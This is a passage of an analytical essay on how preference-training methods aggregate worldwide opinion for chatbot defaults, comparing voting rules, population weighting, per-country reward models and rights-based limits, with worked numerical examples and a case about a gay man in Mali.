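Suppose users ask a chatbot whether a policy is right, and it has to say yes or no. With two possible replies, the Borda winner is the majority's choice. In the invented example from the discussion of population projections, 20% of people in region A support the policy and 60% of people elsewhere do. As region A grows from 19% to 37% of the world, average support falls from 52.4% to 45.2%, so the Borda winner changes from yes to no although nobody's opinion changes.

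How far the model follows the majority depends on how hard the developer trains it. In the ideal case that Halpern and colleagues describe, the model's chance of giving a reply is proportional to

(its chance before preference training) × exp(β × its reward)

where β measures how strongly training pushes the model towards high rewards. At 52.4% support, the reward for yes is ln(52.4/47.6), or about 0.10, above the reward for no. At 45.2% it is about 0.19 below.

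If the model was equally likely to say yes or no before this training, a β of 1 makes it say yes 52.4% of the time at first and 45.2% later. With a β of 10, the figures are 72% and 13%, and with a β of 50, they are 99% and less than 0.01%. The same seven-point change in opinion can therefore change the model's behaviour slightly or reverse it completely, depending on β, a training setting that developers rarely discuss as a matter of fairness.

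The result also depends on the model's starting point. If the model answered yes 90% of the time before preference training, then with a β of 1 the shift in weights would lower its yes answers only from 91% to 88%, a change the new majority would hardly notice.

Under a strict winner-take-all rule, the reversal happens when average support crosses one half. In the example, this happens when region A reaches 25% of the world's population, since 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 60% = 50%. At the rate the UN projects for Africa, this would take about 25 years. The model would then switch from always answering yes to always answering no in a single retraining, after a change in average opinion too small for any survey to detect.

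Sampling error can cause the same reversal at any time. If region A is Africa and the developer reweights the invented pool so that its 20 African raters carry 19% of the total weight, the estimate of support has a standard error of about two points. The pool would then show a majority against the policy about one time in eight, even though 52.4% of people support it.

Some developers make this worse by taking a majority vote among the raters of each pair and training only on the winner. According to Halpern and colleagues, this replaces the Borda rule with the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many head-to-head majorities they win. Training then treats a 52.4% majority the same as a unanimous one. If the developer applies regional weights only after this vote, they can't affect which reply won.

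With three or more replies, the Borda winner may not be the majority's choice. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Three people rank blue first, red second and green third. The other two rank red first, green second and blue third. With two points for first place and one for second, red wins with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2, although most people like blue best. If green had not been an option, blue would have won by three votes to two.

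This could easily happen with the chatbot's yes-or-no question. Suppose the candidate replies include a second version of "no" that everyone finds slightly clumsier than the original. People who favour "yes" rank the clumsy version last and the original "no" second. "Yes" now needs more than two-thirds support to win, so it would lose at 52.4%. Language models often generate several versions of the same answer, so the mix of candidate replies can matter more than carefully chosen regional weights.

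Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda rule tends to pick replies that are broadly acceptable over replies that one group loves and another hates. That may be what a developer wants for a contested default, and it fits the finding by Zhang and colleagues that people's preferences centred on balanced replies. Critics object that the rule rewards blandness.

### Nash learning and the worst-off group

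Nash learning from human feedback treats training as a game instead of giving each reply a single score. Two models each produce a reply, and a model's payoff is the probability that a random rater prefers its reply. The aim is a model that no rival would beat more than half the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this method approximates a voting rule called maximal lotteries.

If one reply beats every other head to head, Nash learning always gives that reply. It would choose blue in the colour example, and the clumsy copy would not change its answer to the yes-or-no question. It randomises when majorities form a cycle, such as when most people prefer red to blue, most prefer blue to green, and most prefer green to red. The Borda rule produces a tie in the simplest such cycle, so small accidents of training would decide the answer.

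Nash learning also has better guarantees about people's welfare. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) compares how much average satisfaction each method can lose in the worst case, and finds that Nash learning loses at most about half as much as the Borda rule. But under Nash learning, a narrow majority still fully determines the model's answer. The model always says yes at 52.4% support and always says no at 45.2%.

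Another family of methods is designed to help whichever group the model serves worst. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) describes one, MaxMin-RLHF, which fits a separate reward model for each group and uses only the reward from the lowest-scoring group at each training step.

In the yes-or-no example, let q be the chance that the model says yes. A random person in region A agrees with the answer with probability 0.2q + 0.8(1 − q), and a random person elsewhere with probability 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q). The lower of these is highest when q is one half, which gives both groups 50%. The result is a coin toss, as it would be for any yes-or-no question on which the groups' majorities disagree. If the developer wants one fixed answer, the answer under this rule is no, because "no" satisfies 40% of people elsewhere while "yes" satisfies only 20% of people in region A.

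Population doesn't appear in this calculation, so the answer doesn't change as region A grows. That makes the rule stable, but it also discards the weights the developer chose. A region with 1% of humanity has as much power as one with 37%. The rule is also very sensitive to how the developer draws the groups. If a small third region had its own group and 90% of its people supported the policy, "no" would satisfy only 10% of them, and the fixed answer would change to "yes".

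Helping the worst-off group can leave the others worse off on average. Srewa and colleagues trained small models to rank survey answers as different American demographic groups would. When they trained one Llama model using only the lowest group's reward, that group scored 0.294 and the average across groups was 0.434. Their own method gives every group some weight, but more to groups the model has recently served badly. With it, the lowest group's score was 0.009 lower, at 0.285, but the average was 0.065 higher, at 0.499.

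On survey questions from countries including Nigeria, Egypt and India, the adaptive method also had higher average and minimum scores than the strict rule for all three models. These tests used multiple-choice questions, and the group rewards came from a model's predictions of survey answers, so the results are weak evidence about advice on marriage. The method has the same drawback for a developer who has already chosen population weights, because a group whose recent score is 0.1 lower gets about 2.7 times as much weight, whatever its size.

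### Population-proportional alignment

A rule can also make the model's answers as varied as people's opinions. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025), Kim, Zhang and colleagues, mostly at MIT, propose two axioms, or formal requirements, for doing this.

The axiom of population-proportional alignment concerns how often the model gives each group's favourite reply. If a share w_k of people rank reply k first, and the model gives that reply with probability p_k, then

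p_k / w_k ≥ α

must hold for every reply, with α above zero. An α of 1 means exact proportionality. Under standard training without any limit on how far the model moves, or under Nash learning, a reply that 47.6% of people favour may never appear, so α is zero.

The axiom of population-bounded manipulability limits what a group can gain by lying. If the people who favour a reply make up a share w of the population and misreport their other preferences, the chance that the model gives that reply must not exceed γ₁w + γ₂, where γ₁ is positive and the two constants add up to 1. This limit is below 1 unless w is 1, so only a group that includes everyone can be certain of getting its way.

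Kim and colleagues use an example to show why the limit is useful. In a population choosing among three replies, 30% rank them 1, 2, 3, 45% rank them 2, 1, 3, and the remaining 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Reply 1 wins under the Borda rule. But if the 45% pretend to rank reply 1 last, reply 2 wins, and a minority gets its favourite every time. An organised campaign could manipulate a public consultation about AI in the same way.

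One simple rule satisfies both axioms perfectly. The developer picks a person at random for each answer and gives that person's favourite reply, which social choice theorists call random dictatorship. However, the developer has to know people's favourites, and comparisons between pairs don't always reveal them. Kim and colleagues prove this with two populations:

- In one population, a third of people rank the replies 1, 2, 3, a third rank them 2, 1, 3, and a third rank them 3, 1, 2.
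- In the other, two-thirds rank them 1, 2, 3 and a third rank them 3, 2, 1.

In both populations, two-thirds of people prefer reply 1 to reply 2, two-thirds prefer 1 to 3, and two-thirds prefer 2 to 3. The comparison data are identical, but reply 2 is the favourite of a third of people in one population and of nobody in the other. No algorithm that uses only these data can be exactly proportional for both.

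The algorithm that Kim and colleagues propose uses an upper limit instead. People who rank a reply first prefer it in every comparison, so their share can't be larger than the reply's worst head-to-head result, u. The model gives each reply in proportion to that limit:

p_i = u_i / (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_M)

For the two populations above, the worst results are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, so the model gives the three replies 50%, 25% and 25% of the time. Every favourite reply gets at least three-quarters of its proportional share, whichever population is real. In the example with the liars, the same lie would raise reply 2's share from 36% to 45%, the group's true size.

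With two replies, the limits add up to 1 and the algorithm is exactly proportional. In the yes-or-no example, the model would say yes 52.4% of the time at first and 45.2% later. Population growth would change its behaviour by about seven percentage points, as much as it changes average opinion. The table shows how often a chatbot would say yes under each rule.

| Rule | When 52.4% support the policy | When 45.2% support it |
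|---|---|---|
| Standard training, β = 50 | 99% | under 0.01% |
| Nash learning | 100% | 0% |
| Worst-off region, random answers allowed | 50% | 50% |
| Worst-off region, one fixed answer | 0% | 0% |
| Population-proportional | 52.4% | 45.2% |

Duplicate replies can still skew the proportional algorithm's results. Adding a clumsier copy of "no" makes no difference, because nobody prefers it to the original. But if people are evenly split between two equally good versions of "no", each version has a limit of 47.6%, and the share of "yes" answers falls from 52.4% to about 36%. Developers would need to merge equivalent replies before using the algorithm.

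Kim and colleagues first tested the algorithm on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Standard training and Nash learning recommended films that people preferred to a randomly chosen film 78% and 77% of the time, but both had an α of zero. The proportional algorithm had an α of 0.49, but people preferred its recommendations to a random film only 60% of the time. The researchers can adjust this trade-off by making the model favour replies with high limits more strongly, but no rule can be proportional and also always choose a reply that beats every other.

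The results with language models were weaker. The researchers trained a model with 3 billion parameters on the colour preferences of 1,000 simulated people. The proportional version had an α of 0.09, meaning that at least one colour appeared at about a tenth of the rate its supporters' numbers justified. Direct preference optimization scored zero to four decimal places. On more ordinary prompts, with two simulated groups of 80% and 20% of the population, the algorithm raised α from 0.38 to 0.50 when the groups differed over style, but only from 0.13 to 0.14 when they differed in expertise. The mathematics is sound, but nobody has yet trained a language model that answers in close proportion to real public opinion.

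Better data would help more than a better algorithm. The impossibility result applies only when raters do nothing but compare pairs of replies. If they also name their favourite from a set of replies, a developer can count the favourites and apply regional weights to the count.

### When a random answer is acceptable

A model that answers in proportion to opinion gives only slightly fewer people the answer they favour than majority rule does when opinion is almost evenly split, which is when majority rule is most arbitrary. At 52.4% support, a model that always says yes gives 52.4% of people the answer they favour, while a proportional model does so for 50.1% (0.524² + 0.476²). The gap is wider at 90% support, where the figures are 90% and 82%.

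For some behaviour, even a small chance of the wrong answer is too much. If 5% of people have a mistaken belief about a drug dose, a chatbot should not give that dose 5% of the time. Answering in proportion to people's views would also make refusals almost useless. If the model helps with a dangerous request 5% of the time, someone who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting help at least once.

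The difficult cases are contested moral questions. Suppose two women in the same situation ask a chatbot whether they should get divorced, and by chance it treats the marriage as sacred in one reply and as a private choice in the other. Each woman could reasonably complain that the difference had nothing to do with her. A lottery is fair when two patients equally need a single dose of medicine, but advice isn't scarce. The chatbot could ask each woman what matters to her, and it could tell both that people disagree and explain why.

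Random variation is much easier to defend among replies that most people accept. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 Malaysians whether each of three replies to a prompt was acceptable, instead of which was best. One example is the date of the country's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, including Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963. Three people judged the replies to each prompt. For 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two replies were each acceptable to at least two of the three people, though not necessarily the same two.

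Chua and colleagues interpret this as evidence that people's different cultural frames make several replies valid, but the result can be explained without that assumption. Participants accepted 65% of all replies, and if they had done so independently at random, about 80% of prompts would have passed the same test. Still, the study shows that forced choices can hide widespread agreement about what is acceptable. A developer could ask people which replies are acceptable, discard any that most people in some region reject, and let the model vary among the rest. For a question about divorce, this might leave several balanced replies, so the developer wouldn't need to choose between the extremes.

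### One weighted model or a version for each country

Separate versions for each region would avoid much of this conflict. In the yes-or-no example, region A's version would answer no and the version for everyone else would answer yes. At the start, 63.8% of people (0.19 × 80% + 0.81 × 60%) would get the answer they favour, compared with 52.4% under a single majority rule. After region A had grown, the figures would be 67.4% and 54.8%. Neither version would change its answer because of population growth elsewhere.

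Telling the model where its user lives made little difference in the tests by Wedgwood and colleagues, so building such versions takes more than that. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) instead trained separate reward models for seven countries in PRISM (Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada).

The method starts with a "global" reward model that other researchers had trained on broad preference data. The full version first drops comparisons on which the global model already agrees with the country's rater, then reduces the weight of those on which it strongly disagrees. At the basic setting, a comparison gets a weight of exp(−1), or 0.37, if the global model scores the rater's rejected reply one point above the preferred one, and 0.05 if the gap is three points.

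With a small, older reward model, the global version correctly predicted 58.6% of the preferences of people in these countries on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Ordinary training on each country's data raised this to 62.1%, and the best version of the new method reached 63.4%. The gains were much smaller with a larger, newer reward model, where the global version scored 62.6%, ordinary country training 62.9%, and the best version of the new method 63.0%.

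South Africa, the only African country in the study, benefited least from ordinary country training. Training on South African preferences made both reward models about two percentage points worse at predicting those preferences. The new weighting reversed this loss but improved on the global models by less than one point.

The weighting also partly defeats the purpose of steering, because a developer who gives a country more weight and then discounts its unusual opinions takes back some of that weight. Oh and colleagues reduce the influence of views that differ sharply from the global model to avoid what they call skewed preferences, and they point out that some of those comparisons may be mistakes. But a strong disagreement with a model trained mostly on other people's preferences may also be what a country's raters most wanted to express. The researchers tested the older reward model on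 comparisons where the country's raters had disagreed with the global version. With ordinary country training, its choices matched the raters' 27% of the time. Adding the new weighting without dropping any comparisons reduced this to 18%.

Oh and colleagues also report that average similarity to national survey answers rose from 83.0% to 89.7%. The average covers only four countries, chosen partly because the method had worked best there in the earlier test. Australia's score fell slightly. All the training data were in English, so the Chilean and Mexican versions reflect people who were willing to chat with an AI in a second language. The researchers warn that views vary within each country, and that the same technique could produce propaganda tailored to each region.

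Training a separate version for each country takes far more data than training a single model, because each version depends on its own raters. For the Democratic Republic of the Congo, there may be no usable comparisons. Each version also needs its own weights and aggregation rule, since in the example 40% of people outside region A would still get an answer they oppose. A Nigerian in London may not want the version the company assigns her.

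In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) suggests a more flexible arrangement that keeps raters' preferences separate until the model answers. The developer learns a small set of shared scoring functions and describes each rater as a mixture of them. When a user asks a question, the system generates several replies, a jury of these simulated raters ranks them, and an explicit voting rule selects one. The developer could use a jury drawn from one country for a local default and a jury drawn from the whole world for behaviour that has to be the same for everyone. As Africa's population grew, the developer could change the jury instead of retraining the model.

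To add a new rater, the developer only has to estimate her mixture of the scoring functions, and Freedman cites research in which ten comparisons were enough. But the functions themselves come from the original rater pool and stay fixed. If that pool contained no Congolese raters, the functions might not include what Congolese people care about most, and no mixture of them could represent it. Freedman has tested the system only on simulated raters meant to resemble people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. In those tests, both the membership of the jury and the voting rule substantially changed which reply won.

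## Setting limits on what majority preferences can decide

Some questions may not be suitable for public opinion to decide, however it is weighted or aggregated. Suppose a man who has told a chatbot nothing else about himself writes that he has fallen in love with another man and asks what he should do. In 2025, Pew Research Center found that 96% of adults in Nigeria and 59% in India considered homosexuality morally unacceptable, compared with 39% in the United States and 5% in Germany. The average for these four countries is 50% if they count equally and 58% if they are weighted by population. With the UN's projected populations for 2100, the weighted average would be 61%, even if the percentage in each country stayed the same.

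Four countries don't represent the world, and the unweighted average across all 25 surveyed countries is only 35%. People who disapprove may also not want a chatbot to express disapproval. But per-capita weighting could plausibly favour a disapproving default, and Nigeria's population growth would strengthen that effect.

The reply could matter a great deal to the man. In May 2026, ILGA World, a federation of LGBTI organisations, counted 65 UN member states that criminalise consensual same-sex acts. The total had recently risen for the first time in almost a decade, even though Saint Lucia decriminalised such acts and Botswana removed the last of its colonial-era provisions. Stewart (2026), in *Homosexuality is now illegal in 66 nations*, reports that Niger adopted a law against homosexuality in June. Mali had adopted one in December 2024. Manoël-Florisse (2026), in *Mali*, reports that two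 men suspected of being gay were murdered in Bamako, the capital, in October 2026, and that the first prison sentences under Mali's new law came about a week later.

Changing the regional weights can't give gay people much more influence, because they are a minority everywhere. If 4% of people in every country are gay, any set of regional weights gives them 4% of the total.

### A floor of rights

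A floor is a set of limits that apply before the developer counts preferences. The developer rules out some replies, then uses weighted preferences to choose among the rest. This differs from giving harm a large negative score, because a large enough majority can outweigh a score. Gabriel likewise describes rights as individuals' claims against collectives, and says these claims "resist aggregation". He also notes that training methods tend to enforce such constraints only approximately, so a developer would have to test how often the model breaks them.

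Someone still has to decide what the floor contains. Gabriel looks for principles that people with different moral beliefs could each accept for their own reasons, which the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus. Gabriel objects to starting with the principles of justice that each society endorses, arguing that controlling a territory doesn't give anyone the right to decide how AI is used there, and that some practices are oppressive even when most people support them.

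Gabriel's main candidate for a global consensus is human rights. People in many cultures agree that individuals deserve some protection from violence, though some believe this because they think life is sacred, others because they see rights as a contract between citizen and state, and others because rights have worked well in practice. He finds less agreement on positive rights, such as a right to health care. Human rights doctrine also mainly concerns how states treat people, so someone has to work out what it requires of a chatbot.

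It gives a clear answer to only part of the question about the man in love. A model that helped a neighbour find and attack him would violate a right on any plausible list. A reply that politely told him his relationship was wrong might upset him, but it is much harder to say which right that would violate.

Gabriel also considers Rawls's veil of ignorance, which is like Harsanyi's thought experiment except that people don't know their own moral beliefs either. Someone who might be either the man in Bamako or his devout father would surely reject a default that could get the man killed. She might be less sure about rejecting a default of polite disapproval, since she could share the father's faith.

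Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose a different floor. They want AI to be as competent as possible while staying factually accurate, honest and lawful, with public preferences deciding only what those limits leave open. This has an advantage over a list of rights, because developers can check accuracy against evidence instead of raters' approval. But an accurate, honest and lawful reply could still condemn the man.

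Lawfulness may even work against him where the law forbids his relationship. Kazeev and Phan anticipate some of this, saying their standard doesn't assume every law is just and mainly forbids helping with things like fraud, bribery and fabricated evidence. They also distinguish laws that make a model leave something out from laws that make it state a falsehood. Kazakhstan and Belarus, for example, have banned sharing information on "non-traditional sexual orientations", according to ILGA World. On Kazeev and Phan's view, a model there could say less and disclose that the law restricts its answer, but it shouldn't make false claims about gay people.

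### Norms for a role instead of summed preferences

Another approach is to ask what a good assistant would do instead of what most people would like it to say. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues that AI systems should follow norms suited to their roles, and that the people each system affects should negotiate those norms. Raters often apply a standard for assistants already, rather than reporting what they enjoy, as when they mark a reply as harmful.

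On this account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone values, helps them make an informed choice and refuses to harm others directly. So the chatbot should find out what the man wants, tell him about any danger and leave the decision to him. A church could run its own chatbot with a different role, and people who used it would expect to hear the church's teaching.

Even with negotiation, a majority can overlook harm to others. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* warns that if most raters don't notice some kinds of discrimination, a model that learns from their majority judgments will almost certainly cause harm. It suggests giving more weight to the people the harm would affect most, partly because they tend to know more about it. When people seriously disagree, a developer might even give all the weight to the person who objects most strongly.

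That last rule could easily go wrong here. The strongest objection might come from a believer who thinks any acceptance of the relationship is a grave sin. Baum discusses such "protected" values, which people refuse to trade off against anything else. If two people have opposing protected values, measuring how strongly they hold them can't settle the dispute.

Contractualism, a family of moral theories based on agreement, offers a way to compare the two objections. In one version, a standard is acceptable if nobody could reasonably reject it. The man objects to a default that exposes him to attack because he might die, while the believer objects to a safer reply because it offends his convictions. The man's objection is clearly weightier. But the two objections would be much closer in weight if the proposed standard required the chatbot to praise same-sex relationships to everyone.

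Kazeev and Phan reject contractualism because a fair negotiation among people with bad values may endorse those values. Defenders can reply that a contract nobody could reasonably reject differs from whatever a particular group signs. That reply is fair, but it requires someone to judge which objections are reasonable, and that judgment protects the man more than the negotiation does.

### What people would want if they knew more

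Many people's views about homosexuality rest partly on factual beliefs, such as whether it is an illness. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested in 2004 that a very powerful AI should therefore follow humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. Baum describes this as working out what people would want if they were much better at thinking the matter through, and combining the results. The strength of a preference would count as well as the number of people who hold it, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%.

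Regional weights would matter less if reflection brought people's wishes closer together. In the earlier invented example, where opinion in two regions was 40 points apart, an 18-point change in population share moved the average by 7.2 points. If reflection closed a fraction c of that gap, the effect would be

7.2 × (1 − c)

With c at 0.75, the average would move by 1.8 points. If everyone's wishes converged completely, it wouldn't move at all, and the developer could use almost any weights.

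Nobody knows whether people's wishes would converge. Learning might make people more tolerant, since Pew found that people with less education were more likely to condemn most of the behaviours in its survey. But 96% of Nigerians condemn homosexuality, so at least 80% of the most educated fifth of Nigerians must condemn it too. Trends over time aren't a reliable guide either. Between 2013 and 2025, the share of Kenyans who called divorce morally unacceptable fell from 59% to 30%, while the share of Indians rose from 53% to 65%.

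Baum doubts that idealised values would always be better. He cites the philosopher David Benatar, whose careful reasoning led him to conclude that having children is wrong and that humanity should die out. Designers would also have to choose whether people reflect alone or together, and for how long. Each choice could change the result, and nobody could check it by asking the people concerned.

Baum instead proposes that designers make the ethical choice directly and justify it, whether or not they also aggregate people's views. Suppose 58% of people want the disapproving reply and 42% oppose it, including all of the 4% who are gay. The developer could produce a tie by counting each gay person five times, since 5 × 4% + 38% = 58%. But choosing a weight because it gives the desired answer hides the ethical decision. It would be more honest to state that the default won't condemn people for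 being gay, and to defend that rule.

### Whether a floor is a veto on everyone else

Even when limits are stated openly, the people who set them will mostly come from countries that are already overrepresented. Suppose that Africans and everyone else disagree on 10 of 100 questions, and a company in California fixes its answers to those 10 so that majority preferences can't change them. The company could then raise Africa's weight from 19% to 37% without changing any answers, because Africans would gain influence only over questions on which they already agreed with everyone else.

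Gabriel's evidence gives this objection some support. He cites a review of 84 codes of AI ethics, which found that many of them endorsed the same broad principles, including fairness and privacy. But companies had written the largest share of the codes, and regions such as Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America had little representation. He concludes that it may be too early to speak of a global consensus.

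Zhang and Lu go further in *Beyond Preference Aggregation*, arguing that alignment to supposedly universal values risks reproducing colonial hierarchies. They mention reports that workers in Kenya earned less than $2 an hour reviewing disturbing material for AI systems. Some Africans are therefore already enforcing limits they did not help write.

But Zhang and Lu also warn against treating the "Global South" as a bloc with a single set of preferences. They want people's authority to depend more on their exposure to harm than on their nation or culture. In this case, the people most exposed include gay Malians and Nigerians, whose interests a national majority doesn't represent. A limit that protects them can't be dismissed as a purely Western preference.

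The disputed laws aren't purely local either. Botswana's came from colonial rule. Experts cited in *The rise of anti-LGBTQ+ laws across Africa* (Marsden, 2026) attribute the recent laws partly to politicians looking for scapegoats and a backlash against the West, but also to conservative groups from the United States.

One test of the veto objection is who wrote and accepted the documents that a floor might use. The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. The main drafters included people from Lebanon, China and Chile as well as France and the United States, but none of the eight countries on the drafting committee was African. Only four of the UN's 58 members were African countries. Egypt, Ethiopia and Liberia voted for the declaration, and South Africa abstained. Most Africans lived under colonial rule and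 had no say. The declaration isn't a treaty, so states never ratified it.

The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights has a much better claim to African support. African jurists drafted it, the Organisation of African Unity adopted it in 1981, and every member of the African Union except Morocco has ratified it. It protects everyone's life and physical integrity "without distinction of any kind". In 2014 the commission that monitors the charter condemned violence against people because of their real or supposed sexual orientation.

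Ratification shows what governments accepted, which may not be what their people think. The charter also doesn't mention sexual orientation, and its provisions include state protection of the family and traditional morals. The two documents therefore support a limit on helping anyone attack the man, but not a requirement that chatbots approve of his relationship.

Imprisoning people for gay sex is a harder case. In 1994 the UN's Human Rights Committee found that laws against private same-sex acts violate the right to privacy in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Many countries that have ratified the covenant still have such laws. A developer who refuses to help the police identify gay people can cite the committee's interpretation of a treaty those countries accepted, but can't claim that their governments agree with that interpretation.

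Another test is whether a proposed limit ever overrules majorities in rich countries. Pew found that 90% of Americans consider extramarital affairs morally wrong, as do at least half of adults in every country surveyed. If moral disapproval doesn't justify helping a mob find a gay man in Bamako, it also doesn't justify helping an angry husband in Ohio track down his wife and her lover. A rule against helping to hunt people down for their private relationships applies to both cases, so it doesn't single out one continent.

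A limit should also cover inconvenient rights. Hungary has banned Pride marches, so a developer who cites freedom of assembly should apply it in Hungary as well as in Africa. The African Charter includes a right to economic development, which many Africans may care about more than the freedoms Western companies usually cite. A company that takes only the parts of human rights law its staff already support is much easier to accuse of imposing a veto.

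History is another reason to keep the floor small. According to Our World in Data (2026), most of the world's countries have prohibited homosexual acts at some point. If officials in London had written a floor for AI in 1950, they might have required chatbots to condemn the man, and they would probably have been confident that they were right.

### What numbers show if there are moral truths

How much a majority should decide depends partly on what morality is, which is the subject of metaethics. Moral realists think some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, as some medical claims are. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that if realists are right, alignment becomes a problem of estimation. A survey may then provide evidence about which answer is correct, but it can't make an answer correct.

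The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 when a majority's opinion is good evidence. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, and that each of n people independently has a probability p of choosing the right one. If n is odd, the chance that the majority is right is

P = sum over all k > n/2 of [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If three people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, more often than any one member. If each person is right 55% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 84% of the time, and the majority in a group of 1,001 is right more than 99.9% of the time.

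The result reverses if people are more likely to be wrong than right. With a p of 0.45, a majority of 1,001 people is right less than 0.1% of the time. Prejudice against a minority could easily push p below one half. Opinion on homosexuality has changed enormously in some countries. If the moral truth didn't change with it, large majorities must have been wrong either before or after. We therefore can't use Condorcet's theorem to decide whether to trust the majority on this subject unless we already have some reason to think people are good at judging it. Baum similarly argues that the "wisdom of the crowd" makes sense only if we have an independent standard for what counts as a better result.

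Independence is the other requirement, and shared upbringing weakens it. Suppose that everyone in a country learns their view of homosexuality from the same religious tradition, which has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will then be right 60% of the time, whether the country has a million people or a billion. Real societies are less uniform, but even a moderate correlation makes a big difference. If ρ is the correlation between any two people's judgments, n people provide about as much information as

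n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a ρ of 0.1, a thousand people are equivalent to about ten, and so are a billion. When Nigeria's population doubles, the additional Nigerians will provide almost no new evidence if they learn the same views from the same sources.

Counting people rather than traditions can even discard evidence. If three independent traditions each have a 60% chance of being right, the view most of them support is right 64.8% of the time. But if one tradition has more than half the world's people, the result of a global headcount will always match that tradition's view and be right only 60% of the time.

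This doesn't favour rich countries, because Germans and Swedes also learn from each other and from much of the same media. Their near-unanimous acceptance of homosexuality is therefore weaker evidence than two separate discoveries would be. The problem may grow as people everywhere ask the same few chatbots for moral advice. A realist should pay more attention to the reasons people give, and to whether groups reached their views separately, than to how many people hold each view.

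A developer also can't learn from realism which moral claims are true. *Against Coercion* (2026) suggests that humans and AI would have a decent chance of agreeing on values if moral truths existed, but it leaves open what those truths are and how anyone would discover them. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) describes the worry that an AI designed to detect moral facts might mistake a human bias for a moral fact. It adds that an AI designed to follow human attitudes might preserve the same bias by treating it as one of those attitudes.

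### What numbers show if people make morality

Many philosophers think morality depends on people in some way, but they disagree about how. The table shows what five views imply if Nigeria's population doubles while Nigerians' opinions and reasons stay the same.

| What makes an answer right | What numbers contribute | What Nigeria's growth changes |
|---|---|---|
| Moral facts | Evidence, if people judge well and independently | Almost nothing |
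| Principles nobody could reasonably reject | Very little, once someone has raised each objection | Nothing, unless the new people have new objections |
| A bargain for mutual benefit | Bargaining power | The terms, if a larger population has more to offer or withhold |
| The norms of each culture | Evidence of what those norms are | Nothing outside Nigeria |
| Satisfying as many preferences as possible | The total itself | Possibly the right answer |

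Only the last view directly supports changing the default when the four-country average rises from 58% to 61%. It also protects the man least, since the mild pleasure of enough strangers could outweigh his fear.

The second view gives him the most protection, because one person's serious objection can defeat a principle no matter how many people would benefit slightly from it. Under this view, a complaint shared by a billion people still counts as one complaint. A developer would therefore need to hear every kind of objection, which requires interviewing people in small and unpopular groups as well as large ones.

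Cultural relativism gives outsiders no standard by which to call Nigerian norms wrong, which may make it seem more favourable to Nigeria. But it also gives Nigerians no authority over Swedes, so it provides no reason to want a global average and leads naturally to a separate default for each culture. It offers little guidance on rules that every country has to share. It also leaves unclear which culture a gay Nigerian belongs to, since he may reject his neighbours' norms and share those of friends in Lagos and abroad.

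*The Specification Trap* argues that data about people's behaviour can't show which procedure for making morality is correct. It adds that people may reach different conclusions if they reason in a world without AI than in one that AI has changed. A developer who chooses a procedure is therefore making another contestable ethical choice.

A developer can defend counting people without settling any of this. Gabriel argues that even someone who knew the true morality couldn't expect to persuade everyone by evidence and reason, so imposing it would be a form of domination. A headcount can be a fair way for people who disagree to decide together, even if it isn't a good way to discover the truth. On this view, Nigeria's growth should change some defaults, because there will be more Nigerians with a claim to take part.

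The reason for giving everyone an equal say is that they are moral equals, and that reason can't easily justify a default that puts some of them in danger. *Justice After Identity* (2026) similarly treats preferences as evidence relevant to alignment but not as its final standard, partly because majority values can impose serious burdens on minorities.

### Deciding whether a question belongs in the count

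The different views overlap enough to suggest a procedure that doesn't depend on choosing one of them:

1. Divide the question into parts, since a reply can be right about one and wrong about another.
2. Use evidence to answer any part that is a matter of fact.
3. Consider a limit if one of the possible answers would help expose people to violence, imprisonment or comparable harm.
4. Let users decide anything that affects only themselves.
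5. Count weighted preferences on whatever is left.

Before a proposed limit joins the floor, the developer should be able to state it without naming a region and give an example of a majority in a rich country that it would overrule. Panels from each of the world's regions should then vote on it. The panels should include both people the limit would protect and people who object to it.

The approval threshold strongly affects whether a reasonable limit passes. If each of six regional panels has an independent 80% chance of approving the limit, all six will approve it only 26% of the time, while at least five will approve it 66% of the time. Requiring five approvals seems better because no single region can block a limit and the rich regions can't impose one by themselves.

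For the man in love, the first step is to separate the legal facts, his safety, his own beliefs and the chatbot's moral stance. Mali's law and the danger of telling the wrong person are matters of fact, so the chatbot should describe both accurately, whatever most people would like it to say. A limit should stop it from helping anyone expose or attack him. If he asks for advice consistent with his faith, the chatbot can give it.

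The remaining question is whether the chatbot should offer a moral opinion he hasn't asked for. Neither human rights document settles this, so the preference count can decide it, as long as the candidate replies include balanced ones and all stay within the limits. Some people will think this gives the majority too much power, because repeated disapproval can harm someone who is already isolated. They could propose a stricter limit, but they would have to persuade the panels.

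Developers should also publish what they exclude. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends reporting what a system constrains, who defined each constraint and whether it suppresses some populations disproportionately. Developers could also count how often the floor overrules the majority in each region. If it does so on 20 questions in Africa and two in Europe, they should check whether they have overlooked harms that European majorities support. The difference wouldn't prove bias, since majority preferences in some regions may endanger more people.

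The ten-year review of the weighting rule could also cover these limits. Removing a protection should be harder than adding one, because people who lose it may be in prison or in hiding by the next review. Limits will therefore tend to accumulate, and each one narrows what future majorities can decide, so developers should add them sparingly.
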